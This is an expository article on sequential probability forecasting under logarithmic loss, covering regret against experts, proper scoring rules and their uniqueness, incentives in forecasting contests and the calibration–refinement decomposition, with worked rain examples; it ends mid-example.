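# Sequential probability forecasting under logarithmic loss: regret, wealth and calibration

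## The forecasting game and logarithmic loss

In sequential probability forecasting, a forecaster assigns probabilities to a series of events one at a time, learning each outcome before making the next forecast. Information theorists call this sequential probability assignment. Weather forecasters face the problem every day, and data compression and repeated betting are mathematically the same problem. The central score is logarithmic loss (log loss), the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An unusual advantage of log loss over other scores is that, for any class of rival forecasters, a formula gives the best guarantee that anyone can have against them on every possible sequence of outcomes.

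### The rules of the game

Each round of the game begins in the evening, when a forecaster states a probability of rain for the next day. If she says 0.7, she commits to 0.3 for a dry day. Once everyone has seen whether it rained, she incurs a loss that depends only on the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. She makes each forecast knowing all the earlier outcomes, and her score after n rounds is the sum of her n losses. With more than two outcomes (rain, snow, dry), she gives a probability to each, the probabilities add up to one, and the rest of the game is the same.

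In their survey *Universal Prediction*, Merhav and Feder (1998) use the example of a weatherman to explain why anyone would want probabilities. A forecast of "70% chance of rain" conveys how confident he is, which a flat "rain" doesn't. But such a forecast is hard to score, because a dry day doesn't show that 70% was wrong. Wu and Szpankowski (2024) point out in *Online Learning under Logarithmic Loss* that the chance of rain differs from day to day and each day yields only one outcome, so nobody can repeat a day to count how often it rains. A useful loss therefore has to score each forecast on a single outcome and accumulate the evidence over many days.

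### Log loss in nats and bits

If p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, her log loss for the round is −ln p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. With logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.443 bits. Suppose it rains:

| Probability she gave to rain | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |
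| 0.01 | 4.605 | 6.644 |

A forecast of 1/2 thus has a loss of one bit. The loss has no upper limit. It grows by about 2.3 nats each time the probability given to the actual outcome falls by a factor of ten. If a forecaster gives probability zero to something that then happens, her total loss is infinite from that day on, however good her other forecasts are. The 0.01 forecast above adds as much loss as about 44 forecasts that gave the actual outcome probability 0.9.

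Many other functions also decrease as p rises. One reason to choose the logarithm is that it makes the loss strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes her expected loss only by reporting the probabilities she believes. Another is that the logarithm turns products into sums, which is the foundation of the whole theory.

### From daily losses to one joint probability

Write y₁, …, yₙ for the outcomes, and pₜ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) for the probability the forecaster gives to outcome yₜ after seeing the earlier ones. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole sequence as the product of these conditional probabilities:

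p(y₁, …, yₙ) = p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂ | y₁) × … × pₙ(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Take the negative logarithm of both sides. On the right, the product becomes a sum of daily losses:

−ln p(y₁, …, yₙ) = −ln p₁(y₁) − ln p₂(y₂ | y₁) − … − ln pₙ(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The forecaster's total log loss equals minus the logarithm of the joint probability she gave to the sequence that occurred. Suppose she forecasts rain with probabilities 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4 on three successive days, and the days turn out wet, wet and dry. Her forecasts gave these outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, so her losses are 0.357, 0.223 and 0.511 nats. The total is 1.091 nats, which equals −ln(0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6) = −ln 0.336.

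Conversely, a joint distribution over all sequences of n days determines a forecast for each day. The probability forecast for the outcome on day t is the probability of the first t outcomes divided by the probability of the first t − 1. Mourtada (2023), in *Universal coding, intrinsic volumes, and metric complexity*, therefore treats forecasting day by day as equivalent to committing to a single distribution over whole sequences before the first day. Over ten days of rain or no rain, there are 1,024 possible sequences. The forecaster's probabilities for them must sum to one, so she can raise the probability of one sequence only by lowering the total probability of the others.

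A forecaster has a joint distribution only if she has a rule that fixes her forecast after every possible sequence of past outcomes, including those that did not occur. If she also looks at satellite pictures, her rule must also take them as input, and the game must be extended to include such side information.

The joint probability also determines how far a sequence can be compressed. By Kraft's inequality, any distribution p over sequences yields a decodable code that stores the sequence y in −log₂ p(y) bits, rounded up to a whole number, and any such code yields a distribution. Total log loss in bits is therefore the length of the compressed weather record, up to rounding. Arithmetic coding produces that record one outcome at a time from the daily forecasts.

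### Entropy and KL divergence

Nothing so far required the weather to be random. Suppose for a moment that it is, and that it rains tomorrow with probability 0.7. A forecaster who announces exactly 0.7 loses 0.357 nats if it rains and 1.204 if it doesn't, so her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats. This number is the entropy of the distribution. For a general distribution p, entropy is

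H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y),

the expected log loss of a forecaster who announces p when outcomes follow p. It measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and knowing the true distribution does not remove it.

Now let an overconfident forecaster announce 0.9 for the same day. Her loss is 0.105 nats with probability 0.7 and 2.303 with probability 0.3, or 0.765 on average. The excess over the entropy, 0.154 nats, is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) between the true distribution p and the announced distribution q:

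KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Wu and Szpankowski show that when the true probability of rain is p, the expected log loss from announcing q is H(p) + KL(p, q). The forecaster can't change the entropy H(p), which depends only on the weather, but her choice of q determines the excess loss KL(p, q). This excess is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so she minimizes her expected loss by announcing p. If the true probability is 0.9 and she announces 0.7, the excess is 0.116 nats. KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping p and q can change its value.

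### Experts and regret

In practice the forecaster doesn't know the true distribution, and there may be none. Her total loss is then hard to interpret. Suppose one forecaster works in a desert for 400 days, forecasts a 1% chance of rain every evening and never sees rain. Her total loss is about 4 nats. Another spends 400 days in a town where it rains on half the days. She gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.8 on 320 days and 0.2 on the other 80, so her total loss is about 200 nats. The second forecaster is clearly more skilful, even though her loss is fifty times as large.

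Worst-case total loss is not a useful criterion for judging forecasters. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n wet or dry days, and the probabilities a forecaster gives them sum to one. She must therefore give some sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and on that sequence she loses at least n ln 2 nats. A forecaster who says 50% every evening loses exactly n ln 2 nats on every sequence, so no forecaster has a smaller worst-case loss, even though her forecasts give no information about the weather.

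Comparing a forecaster with the best possible rule does not help either. For any sequence, some rule happens to give probability one to every outcome that occurs, so its loss is zero. Merhav and Feder regard this as extreme overfitting, since a rule picked to fit the whole sequence is no longer predicting anything. They therefore limit the class of competing rules. They add that such limits are also realistic, because real predictors have finite memory and computing power.

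The competitors go by the name of experts. An expert is any rule that issues a probability forecast each round and against which the forecaster is compared, and it need not have any expertise. "Always say 30%" is an expert. So is "say 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one", and so is a supercomputer's weather model. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best expert in a stated class, chosen in hindsight. The joint-probability identity applies to experts as well, so for log loss the difference collapses into one logarithm. If f(y₁, …, yₙ) is the joint probability that expert f gives to the sequence,

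regret = ln( max f(y₁, …, yₙ) / p(y₁, …, yₙ) ),

where the maximum runs over the experts in the class. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, build their whole treatment of log loss on this ratio. In the three-day example, an expert who announced 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 for rain gave the sequence a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. The forecaster gave it 0.336, and her regret against that expert is ln(0.648/0.336), or 0.66 nats.

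Regret correctly ranks the second forecaster, in the town, above the first, in the desert. The experts here are all the constant forecasts from 0% to 100%. In the desert the best constant is 0%, which has no loss, so the first forecaster's regret is 4 nats. In the town the best constant is 50%, which has a loss of 277 nats, and the second forecaster's regret is −77 nats, which means she beat every expert.

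A regret bound is easiest to interpret as a ratio of probabilities. If regret is at most R, the forecaster gave the actual sequence at least e⁻ᴿ times the probability that the best expert gave it. The same ratio compares the fortunes of two gamblers who divide their money according to these probabilities. When R grows more slowly than the number of rounds n, the bound on regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of 5 nats over 10,000 days averages 0.0005 nats a day.

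How useful such a bound is depends on the class. In a town where dry and wet spells alternate, every constant forecast does badly, so matching the best one achieves little. A richer class sets a higher standard but is harder to match. The minimax regret is the smallest regret that any forecaster can guarantee on every sequence. Adding experts to the class never lowers it, and Mourtada uses it to measure the class's complexity.

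### Guarantees with and without a random source

A minimax guarantee requires no assumption about how outcomes are generated. The forecasts are probabilities, but the outcomes may be random, deterministic or chosen by an adversary. Because the bound holds for every sequence, it also covers an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Regret needs some care in interpretation in that case, since the experts' losses are calculated on outcomes that the forecasts helped to determine.

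The older tradition assumes that the outcomes follow some distribution p in a known class, but that the forecaster does not know which. It compares her expected total loss with that of a forecaster who announces p. By the argument of the rain example, applied to whole sequences, the expected excess is KL(p, q), where q is her joint distribution. Coding theorists call this excess the redundancy. The forecaster wants a single q that keeps it small for every p in the class.

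Mourtada compares redundancy with worst-case regret. Both are defined from ln( p(y₁, …, yₙ) / q(y₁, …, yₙ) ) for every p in the class. Redundancy is its average over sequences drawn from p, and worst-case regret is its maximum over all sequences. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so any bound on worst-case regret also bounds redundancy. The converse fails because a forecaster with low redundancy may do very badly on sequences that are improbable under every distribution in the class. She may meet such sequences if the outcomes do not come from a distribution in the class.

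The stronger, worst-case guarantee often adds little to the redundancy. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, cover finite-memory sources, where the probabilities for the next outcome depend only on a limited number of recent ones. For these sources, the worst-case and average redundancies, measured against the best-fitting source in hindsight, differ by at most a constant as n grows. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski also argue that real environments mostly lie between the adversarial and the purely random, and they study mixed settings, such as one where a random process generates the data that the forecaster sees before each round while the outcomes remain arbitrary.

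### Where the framework came from

Merhav and Feder trace the information-theoretic study of prediction back to Claude Shannon, who related prediction to entropy and used it to estimate the entropy of English. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) considered a gambler who receives tips over a noisy channel and bets at fair odds. He proved that the maximum exponential growth rate of the gambler's capital equals the channel's rate of transmission. Coding theorists, Fitingof and Davisson among the first, then looked for codes that compress well without knowledge of the source, and Rissanen's 1976 work on arithmetic coding connected such codes to sequential forecasts.

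Researchers later moved from random sources to arbitrary sequences. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2001), in *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors*, credit Shtarkov with pioneering the study of worst-case regret in 1987. In 1988, De Santis, Markowski and Wegman brought log loss into online learning, the branch of machine learning in which data arrive one item at a time.

Each field has its own terms for these ideas, which makes the literature harder to search. Learning theorists say "regret" where coding theorists say "(pointwise) redundancy". Meteorologists call log loss "ignorance", the name Roulston and Smith (2002) gave it in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts using information theory* when they proposed it for judging operational weather forecasts. Machine learning researchers call it cross-entropy, and Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025) note in *On the Minimax Regret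 of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* that large language models are trained with this loss to forecast the next token (a word or part of a word).

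## Why log loss makes honest reporting optimal

A forecaster can announce a probability she doesn't believe, and someone who sees only her announcements and the weather usually can't tell. Her honesty therefore depends on how she is scored. A scoring rule is a formula that gives a loss for each pair of forecast and outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the distribution p minimizes her expected loss by announcing p, and strictly proper if every other announcement has a larger expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the problem to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not manipulate. They credit the first clear definition of propriety to John McCarthy in 1956.

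### A rule that rewards exaggeration

The simplest idea is to pay the forecaster the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose she believes that it will rain with probability 0.6, and she announces q. Her expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which rises with q. Honesty earns her 0.52 on average, and announcing certain rain earns her 0.60. Anyone who thinks rain more likely than not should therefore announce 1, and her employer learns only which side of one half her belief is on.

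Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that this linear score also fails for continuous quantities. A forecaster whose belief about a measurement is a bell curve can expect a higher score from reporting a uniform distribution over a narrow interval around the peak than from reporting the bell curve. In 1999, Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger proposed scoring weather forecasts by the probability placed near the observed value, and Gneiting and Raftery find a similar flaw in that score.

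### The proof for log loss

A forecaster who believes p and announces q adds KL(p, q) to her expected log loss, as in the earlier rain example. To prove that log loss is strictly proper, we only need to show that KL(p, q) is positive whenever q differs from p.

Jensen's inequality applies to any concave function, meaning one whose graph bends downwards, as the logarithm's does. The average of the logarithms of some numbers is at most the logarithm of their average. Take the ratios q(y)/p(y) over the outcomes she thinks possible, and average them with weights p(y):

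−KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) ln( q(y)/p(y) ) ≤ ln Σ p(y) × q(y)/p(y) = ln Σ q(y) ≤ ln 1 = 0

So KL(p, q) is never negative. Because the logarithm is strictly concave, the first inequality is an equality only if q(y)/p(y) is the same for every outcome she thinks possible. The second is an equality only if q gives no probability to any other outcome. When both are equalities, the common ratio must be 1, so q equals p.

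For the forecaster who believes 0.6, the two rules compare as follows:

| She announces | Expected linear reward | Expected log loss | Cost of misreporting (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.778 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 0.598 | 1.848 | 1.175 |
| 1 | 0.60 | infinite | infinite |

Since losses add up over rounds, honesty in every round also minimises her expected total loss, as long as her announcements don't influence the weather. The same holds if her employer judges her by regret, because the best expert's loss depends only on the outcomes, and subtracting it doesn't change which announcement is best for her. But honesty may not be optimal under the skill scores that meteorologists often use, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery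 warn that such scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper.

### Every proper rule comes from a concave entropy

Log loss is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a graph of expected loss against the true probability of rain, p, shows how to build them all. A forecaster who announces 0.3 has an expected loss of p times her loss if it rains plus (1 − p) times her loss if it doesn't. On the graph, this is a straight line from her loss on a dry day at p = 0 to her loss on a rainy day at p = 1. Each possible announcement has its own line.

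If the rule is proper, the lowest line at any point p is the one for the announcement p. The height of the lowest line at each p gives a curve H(p), the expected loss of an honest forecaster. This curve is concave because it is the minimum of a set of straight lines. Each line touches the curve at its own announcement and never goes below the curve, so it is a tangent.

The construction also works backwards. Start with any concave curve H, draw its tangent at q, and take the heights at the two edges as the losses:

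loss if it rains = H(q) + (1 − q) H′(q)

loss if it is dry = H(q) − q H′(q)

The resulting rule is proper, and strictly proper if H is strictly concave. Gneiting and Raftery, who call the curve a generalised entropy, credit this theorem to McCarthy and Savage and give a rigorous version for any number of outcomes. Announcing q when the true probability is p adds an expected loss equal to the vertical gap at p between the curve and its tangent at q.

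We get log loss by choosing the ordinary entropy H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), whose slope is H′(q) = ln( (1 − q)/q ). The terms in ln(1 − q) then cancel in the formula for rain, leaving −ln q. The gap between the tangent and the curve is the KL divergence.

For the Brier score, take H(q) = q(1 − q), with slope 1 − 2q. The loss in rain is then q(1 − q) + (1 − q)(1 − 2q) = (1 − q)², and on a dry day it is q². Both are the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and dry as 0. Reporting q instead of p raises the expected loss by (p − q)². With more than two outcomes, the usual Brier score sums the squared differences over all of them, and its entropy is 1 − Σ q(y)². A third common rule, the spherical score, gives a loss of 1 − q(y)/√(Σ q(z)²), where y is the outcome that occurred and the sum runs over all outcomes z.

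The Brier score, log loss and the spherical score all make honesty optimal, but they penalize small errors differently. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares them through the curvature of each rule's entropy. A small error adds an expected loss of about half the squared error times this curvature, which is constant for the Brier score, greatest near 0 and 1 for log loss, and greatest in the middle for the spherical score. Announcing 4% when the true probability is 2% adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, the same as announcing 52% when the true probability is 50%. Under log loss, the first error adds 0.0063 nats and the second adds 0.0008.

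Whether errors near zero deserve this extra weight depends on who uses the forecasts. A farmer might cover crops when the announced chance of frost exceeds some threshold c, losing 1 − c if frost hits uncovered crops and c if the crops are covered needlessly. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a theorem of Schervish showing that, under mild conditions, every proper rule for two outcomes is a weighted sum of such losses over users with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, whereas log loss weights them by 1/(c(1 − c)). This weight grows without limit near 0 and 1, so log loss puts heavy weight on the losses of users who act on very small risks.

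### Why only log loss is local

Log loss depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Statisticians call this property locality. In 1966 Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved that, with three or more outcomes, log loss is the only smooth, strictly proper local scoring rule, up to a scale factor and an added constant.

The proof is short. Suppose the loss is f(q), where q is the probability given to what happened, and there are three outcomes. A forecaster with beliefs p₁, p₂ and p₃ has an expected loss of p₁f(q₁) + p₂f(q₂) + p₃f(q₃). If she is at her best announcement, shifting a sliver of probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2 must leave this sum unchanged to first order, so p₁f′(q₁) = p₂f′(q₂). Strict propriety puts the best announcement at q = p, which gives

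p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂).

Since the third outcome takes the remaining probability, p₁ and p₂ can vary independently. The product x f′(x) must therefore be the same for every x between 0 and 1, which holds only if f(x) = −c ln x + constant. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2019) later showed that the proof works without assuming smoothness, as long as f is decreasing. Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) obtained a corresponding result for continuous quantities, where the added constant may vary with the outcome but not with the forecast.

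With only two outcomes, p₂ = 1 − p₁, so the condition links f′(p) only to f′(1 − p), and many functions satisfy it. For the Brier score, f(p) = (1 − p)², and both sides equal −2p(1 − p). More simply, the probability given to rain fixes the probability given to a dry day, so any rule for two outcomes depends only on the probability given to what happened.

From three outcomes on, the rules can disagree about who forecast better. Suppose that it rains after these two forecasts:

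| Forecast (rain, snow, dry) | Log loss | Brier loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.455 | 0.259 |
| 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.734 | 0.406 | 0.206 |

The forecaster who gave rain the higher probability scores better under log loss, but her rival, who spread the remaining probability more evenly, scores better under the other two rules. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that such disagreements among proper rules can persist even with more data. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities comes first under every proper rule in the long run, but the ranking of two imperfect forecasters may depend on the rule. Among forecasting sites, Metaculus uses log loss and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

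McCutcheon argues that locality is desirable, using the example of a coin and a die whose biases nobody knows. Someone tosses the coin and rolls the die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of landing on six, and Beatrice thinks it has a one-in-two chance. Their forecasts for heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). If the coin lands heads, their log losses are equal, but Amy's Brier loss is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135. Amy's Brier loss is higher because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled.

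Another of McCutcheon's examples, more important for sequential forecasting, has two forecasters predict rain in New York and Tokyo. The first gives a probability of 1/2 for each city, and the second gives 1/3 for New York and 4/5 for Tokyo. Both treat the two cities' weather as independent, and it rains in both. If the judge adds the Brier losses for the two cities, the second forecaster wins with 0.484 to the first's 0.500. If the judge scores one joint forecast over the four combinations of weather, the first wins with 0.750 to the second's 0.844. Under log loss, the totals are 1.386 nats for the first and 1.322 for the second either way, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The winner of a Brier contest over a sequence can therefore depend on how the sequence is divided into forecasts, so the contest needs a convention for dividing it.

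Locality can be a drawback when outcomes have a natural order, such as no rain, light rain and heavy rain. Suppose two forecasters both give "no rain" a probability of 0.6, but one puts the remaining 0.4 on light rain and the other puts it on heavy rain. If the day stays dry, both have a log loss of 0.511, although the first seems closer to the truth. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) contrasts log loss with the ranked probability score, which penalises probability more the further it lies from the true category. This score is also strictly proper. Here it is the sum of the Brier losses for "any rain" and "heavy rain", which gives 0.16 for the first forecaster and 0.32 for the second. Log loss differs between the two only on days when it rains, so a user who has few observations and cares about near misses may reasonably prefer the ranked score.

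The uniqueness result also depends on a strict definition of locality. For continuous quantities, Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, let the loss depend on the slope and curvature of the forecast density at the observed value as well as on its height. They find many proper rules that are local in this wider sense.

### Selten's objections

The economist Reinhard Selten made the best-known case against log loss in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998). He proved that four axioms single out the Brier score, up to a positive linear transformation. Log loss satisfies three of them.

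Selten complained that log loss makes it an "unforgivable sin" to give probability zero to something extremely improbable that then happens. McCutcheon accepts the description and defends the infinite penalty. Someone who truly gives an event probability zero would bet against it at any odds and keep doing so while losing. She can avoid an infinite loss by giving the event even a tiny probability. If she gives it one chance in a trillion and it happens, her loss is only about 28 nats.

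Selten makes a related complaint about tiny probabilities in general. He calls a rule hypersensitive if two forecasts can be arbitrarily close in Euclidean distance and still have an arbitrarily large expected difference in score, as they can under log loss. He points out that a scientist seldom has a good theoretical reason for a probability of 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet the choice may decide which of two theories scores better. McCutcheon replies that the effect is small on average. Suppose a coin lands on its edge with probability 10⁻⁵ and a forecaster says 10⁻¹⁰. Her expected extra loss is about 0.0001 nats per toss, and even if she says 10⁻⁵⁰ it is only about 0.001.

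This reply addresses the average loss, but not the loss on a particular data set in which the coin lands on its edge. On that toss, a forecaster who gave the edge a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ loses 11.5 nats more than one who gave it 10⁻⁵, enough to cancel an advantage of 0.01 nats a toss over 1,150 tosses. Selten wanted to compare theories on experimental data, which are often limited, and his objection still has force for that purpose.

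Log loss fails Selten's neutrality axiom. Selten thought that if one of two theories is true, the expected excess loss of the false one should be the same whichever theory is true. Under log loss, announcing 1% when the true probability is 50% gives an expected excess loss of 1.61 nats, while announcing 50% when the true probability is 1% gives 0.64 nats. Under the Brier score, the expected excess loss is the same in both cases.

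McCutcheon answers with an example in which the Brier score's symmetry breaks down. One forecaster gives event A a probability of 1/2 when the truth is 1/4. Another gives an independent event B a probability of 1/4 when the truth is 1/2. Their expected excess Brier losses are equal. But if each also forecasts the other event correctly, and their joint forecasts are scored over the four combinations, the excess is 4/64 for the first and 5/64 for the second, although neither made a new mistake. Under log loss their excess losses are unequal from the start, at 0.131 and 0.144 nats, but adding a correct forecast of an independent event changes neither. The example shows that neutrality conflicts with separability, the treatment of independent events separately. It doesn't prove that a scientist must care more about separability, but a forecaster who adds up her losses over many rounds would find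 it hard to give up.

In applications, people often cap the loss to avoid an infinite penalty. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a method for training language models to forecast events, shows that a log score is no longer proper if it treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has one chance in 10,000. Reporting this honestly gives her an expected capped loss of 0.00079, while announcing zero gives her 0.00069. She therefore does better by claiming certainty, which the infinite penalty would have discouraged. With two outcomes, a safer fix is to accept only announcements between 0.001 and 0.999. Honesty then remains optimal for beliefs inside that range, and a forecaster with a more extreme belief does best to announce the nearest limit.

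The unbounded loss causes another difficulty when the score is only part of a reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) studies language models that give an answer and a confidence in it, and are rewarded for both a correct answer and an accurate confidence. Honest confidence is optimal under both log loss and the Brier score, but log loss can favor a worse answer. If the reward is a bonus of 1 for a correct answer minus the log loss in nats, an answer with a 27% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.31 under honest confidence, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, has a reward of 0. With the Brier score in place of log loss, the expected reward is the square of the chance of being right, so an answer more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward.

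### Rankings in an exam

*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) examines how often these differences matter in practice, using midterm exams from a graduate decision analysis course at Stanford University. The exam had 15 multiple-choice questions, and students assigned probabilities to four possible answers for each one. The course graded them by log loss. Bickel rescored the answers of 1,030 students over five years using the Brier score, which is equivalent to his quadratic rule, and the spherical score.

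For whole exams, the choice of scoring rule hardly affected the rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.991 between log loss and the Brier score, 0.992 between log loss and the spherical score, and 0.997 between the Brier and spherical scores. On single questions, the correlation between log loss and the Brier score ranged from 0.906 to 0.999.

High correlations can hide large changes for individuals. On one question, at least a tenth of the students would have dropped by 21% or more in rank under the Brier score. On another, a student could have given the correct answer 0.14 less probability than a classmate and still scored at least as well. Under the spherical score, the largest such gap was 0.21. Bickel also re-examined an older weather-forecasting experiment and found that one of the 30 participants would have ranked 11 places higher under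 the Brier score than under log loss. He concludes that log loss is the better rule where rank matters, since students would think it unfair to lose to someone who gave the right answer a lower probability.

The Stanford data support his claim about individual questions more than a general preference for log loss, because adding up scores over 15 questions removed most of the disagreement. All the students knew that log loss would determine their grades, so the data show how other rules would have graded the same answers, but not how students would have answered under those rules.

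### Forecasters who dislike risk

Log loss is proper, so honest reporting is optimal for a forecaster who wants to minimise her expected loss. If her pay depends on her score, she may also care about how much that pay varies. Suppose that she receives a fixed sum plus b dollars times the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome. If she is risk-averse, she values an extra dollar most when she has done badly, so she moves probability towards outcomes that would otherwise leave her with a low score. The probabilities she reports are therefore less extreme than her beliefs.

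Bickel calculated the size of this effect for exponential utility, a standard model in which a single number R, the risk tolerance in dollars, describes her attitude to risk. For log loss his optimality condition has a simple solution, in which she announces probabilities proportional to

p(y)^(1/(1 + b/R)).

If b equals R, she takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results so they sum to 1, so she announces 0.75 when she believes 0.9. If b is a tenth of R, she announces 0.88. If b is below $1,400, someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000 will announce a probability within about 0.03 of her belief when there are two outcomes. Few forecasters face larger stakes, and Bickel concludes that risk aversion usually does little harm.

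Bickel also found that log loss distorts announcements less than the other two rules over a wide range of stakes, even though its penalty is unlimited. The distortion depends on the gap between what the forecaster earns if she is right and if she is wrong. To compare the rules, Bickel scaled them to give the same score to a correct forecast made with certainty, and the same score to a forecast that treated all outcomes as equally likely. On that scale, with two outcomes, log loss has the smallest gap for forecasts up to about 0.9, but it does worse for forecasters who are nearly certain. The ranking doesn't hold under every scaling, so Bickel's reassurance about moderate stakes is better supported than his claim that log loss is the least distorting.

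### Contests for a single prize

The incentive changes more radically when only the top forecaster wins anything. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled a forecaster who cares about beating a rival as well as about her score. She should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than she believes.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters believe that an event will happen with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, and the better score wins a prize. If both are honest, the one who believes 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a probability above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The argument applies to any proper scoring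 rule, so log loss does not prevent this misreporting. Contestants do act on such reasoning. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the website Kaggle to forecast American college basketball, said that he modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then looked for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Honest reporting is not always the best way to win a forecasting contest, even one with many events, contrary to a common belief. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove this for the Brier score in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. In their example, one contestant is far better informed than the rest. Suppose that every event has a favourite that wins with probability 0.9, that only she knows the favourites, and that her rivals always announce 0.5. If she announces 0.9, she beats them when more than 70% of the favourites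 win. If she announces 0.7, she needs only more than 60%. Announcing 0.7 lowers her expected score but makes her lead safer. Monroe and colleagues show that with 32 or more events, announcing 0.7 is better for her than staying close to the truth, provided that her rivals are roughly honest. Under log loss the thresholds are 73% and 60%, so she has the same reason to hedge.

But they also find that two contestants will be approximately honest if both have a real chance of winning and each is sufficiently unsure what the other will announce. These conditions are easier to meet with a moderate number of events, because in a very long contest the less skilful forecaster has little chance of winning.

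Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner deterministically can make honesty strictly optimal in every situation. They instead use a lottery in which a better score gives a larger chance of the prize. With two contestants, each one's chance is one half plus half the difference between her score and her rival's. If they announce 0.8 and 0.9 and the event happens, the Brier score gives them chances of 48.5% and 51.5%. Each contestant maximises her chance by being honest, and her attitude to risk doesn't matter because she either wins the prize or doesn't. Ordinary log loss can't serve as the score here because it is unbounded, so the formula could give chances below 0 or above 1.

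With a single event, such a lottery picks the better forecaster only slightly more often than a coin toss. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches one. But this version guarantees honesty only among forecasters who believe the events are independent, which is seldom true of the weather on successive days.

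## How log loss divides into calibration error and informativeness

A forecaster can report her beliefs honestly and still mislead people. Suppose that on many evenings she believes the probability of rain is 0.9 and announces it, but it rains on only 70% of the following days. Announcing 0.9 minimized the log loss she expected, even though it overstated how often it would rain.

Calibration is agreement between each announced probability and the frequency of the event on the rounds with that forecast. A rain forecaster is perfectly calibrated over n days if, for every probability q she announced, it rained on exactly a fraction q of the days when she announced q. With more than two outcomes, each outcome's frequency must match its announced probability on the rounds that had the same forecast.

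### Grouping rounds by forecast

Take all the rounds on which she announced q. Suppose there were m of them and it rained on a fraction r. She lost −ln q on each of the mr rainy days and −ln(1 − q) on each of the m(1 − r) dry ones, so her loss in this group was

m × ( −r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q) ).

The expression in brackets is the expected log loss from announcing q when the true probability is r, which equals H(r) + KL(r, q). Here r is an observed frequency, so the identity is plain arithmetic and holds whether or not the weather is random. Adding up the groups gives

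total log loss = Σ m H(r) + Σ m KL(r, q).

The first sum is the refinement and the second is the calibration error. Within a group, no constant forecast has a lower loss than the observed frequency. Refinement is therefore the lowest loss she could have reached by replacing each probability she announced with a fixed alternative, and calibration error is how much her loss would have fallen. Refinement depends only on how she sorted the days into groups, so swapping all her forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9 would not change it. It is low when each group is nearly all wet or nearly all dry, so lower refinement means more informative forecasts.

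*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms for any proper loss. For the Brier score, refinement adds up the variance of outcomes within each group, and calibration error adds up the squared gaps between forecast and frequency.

### A miscalibrated forecaster who beats a calibrated one

A forecaster announces 0.9 on 50 days, of which 35 are rainy, and 0.2 on another 50, of which 10 are rainy. Her losses in nats are:

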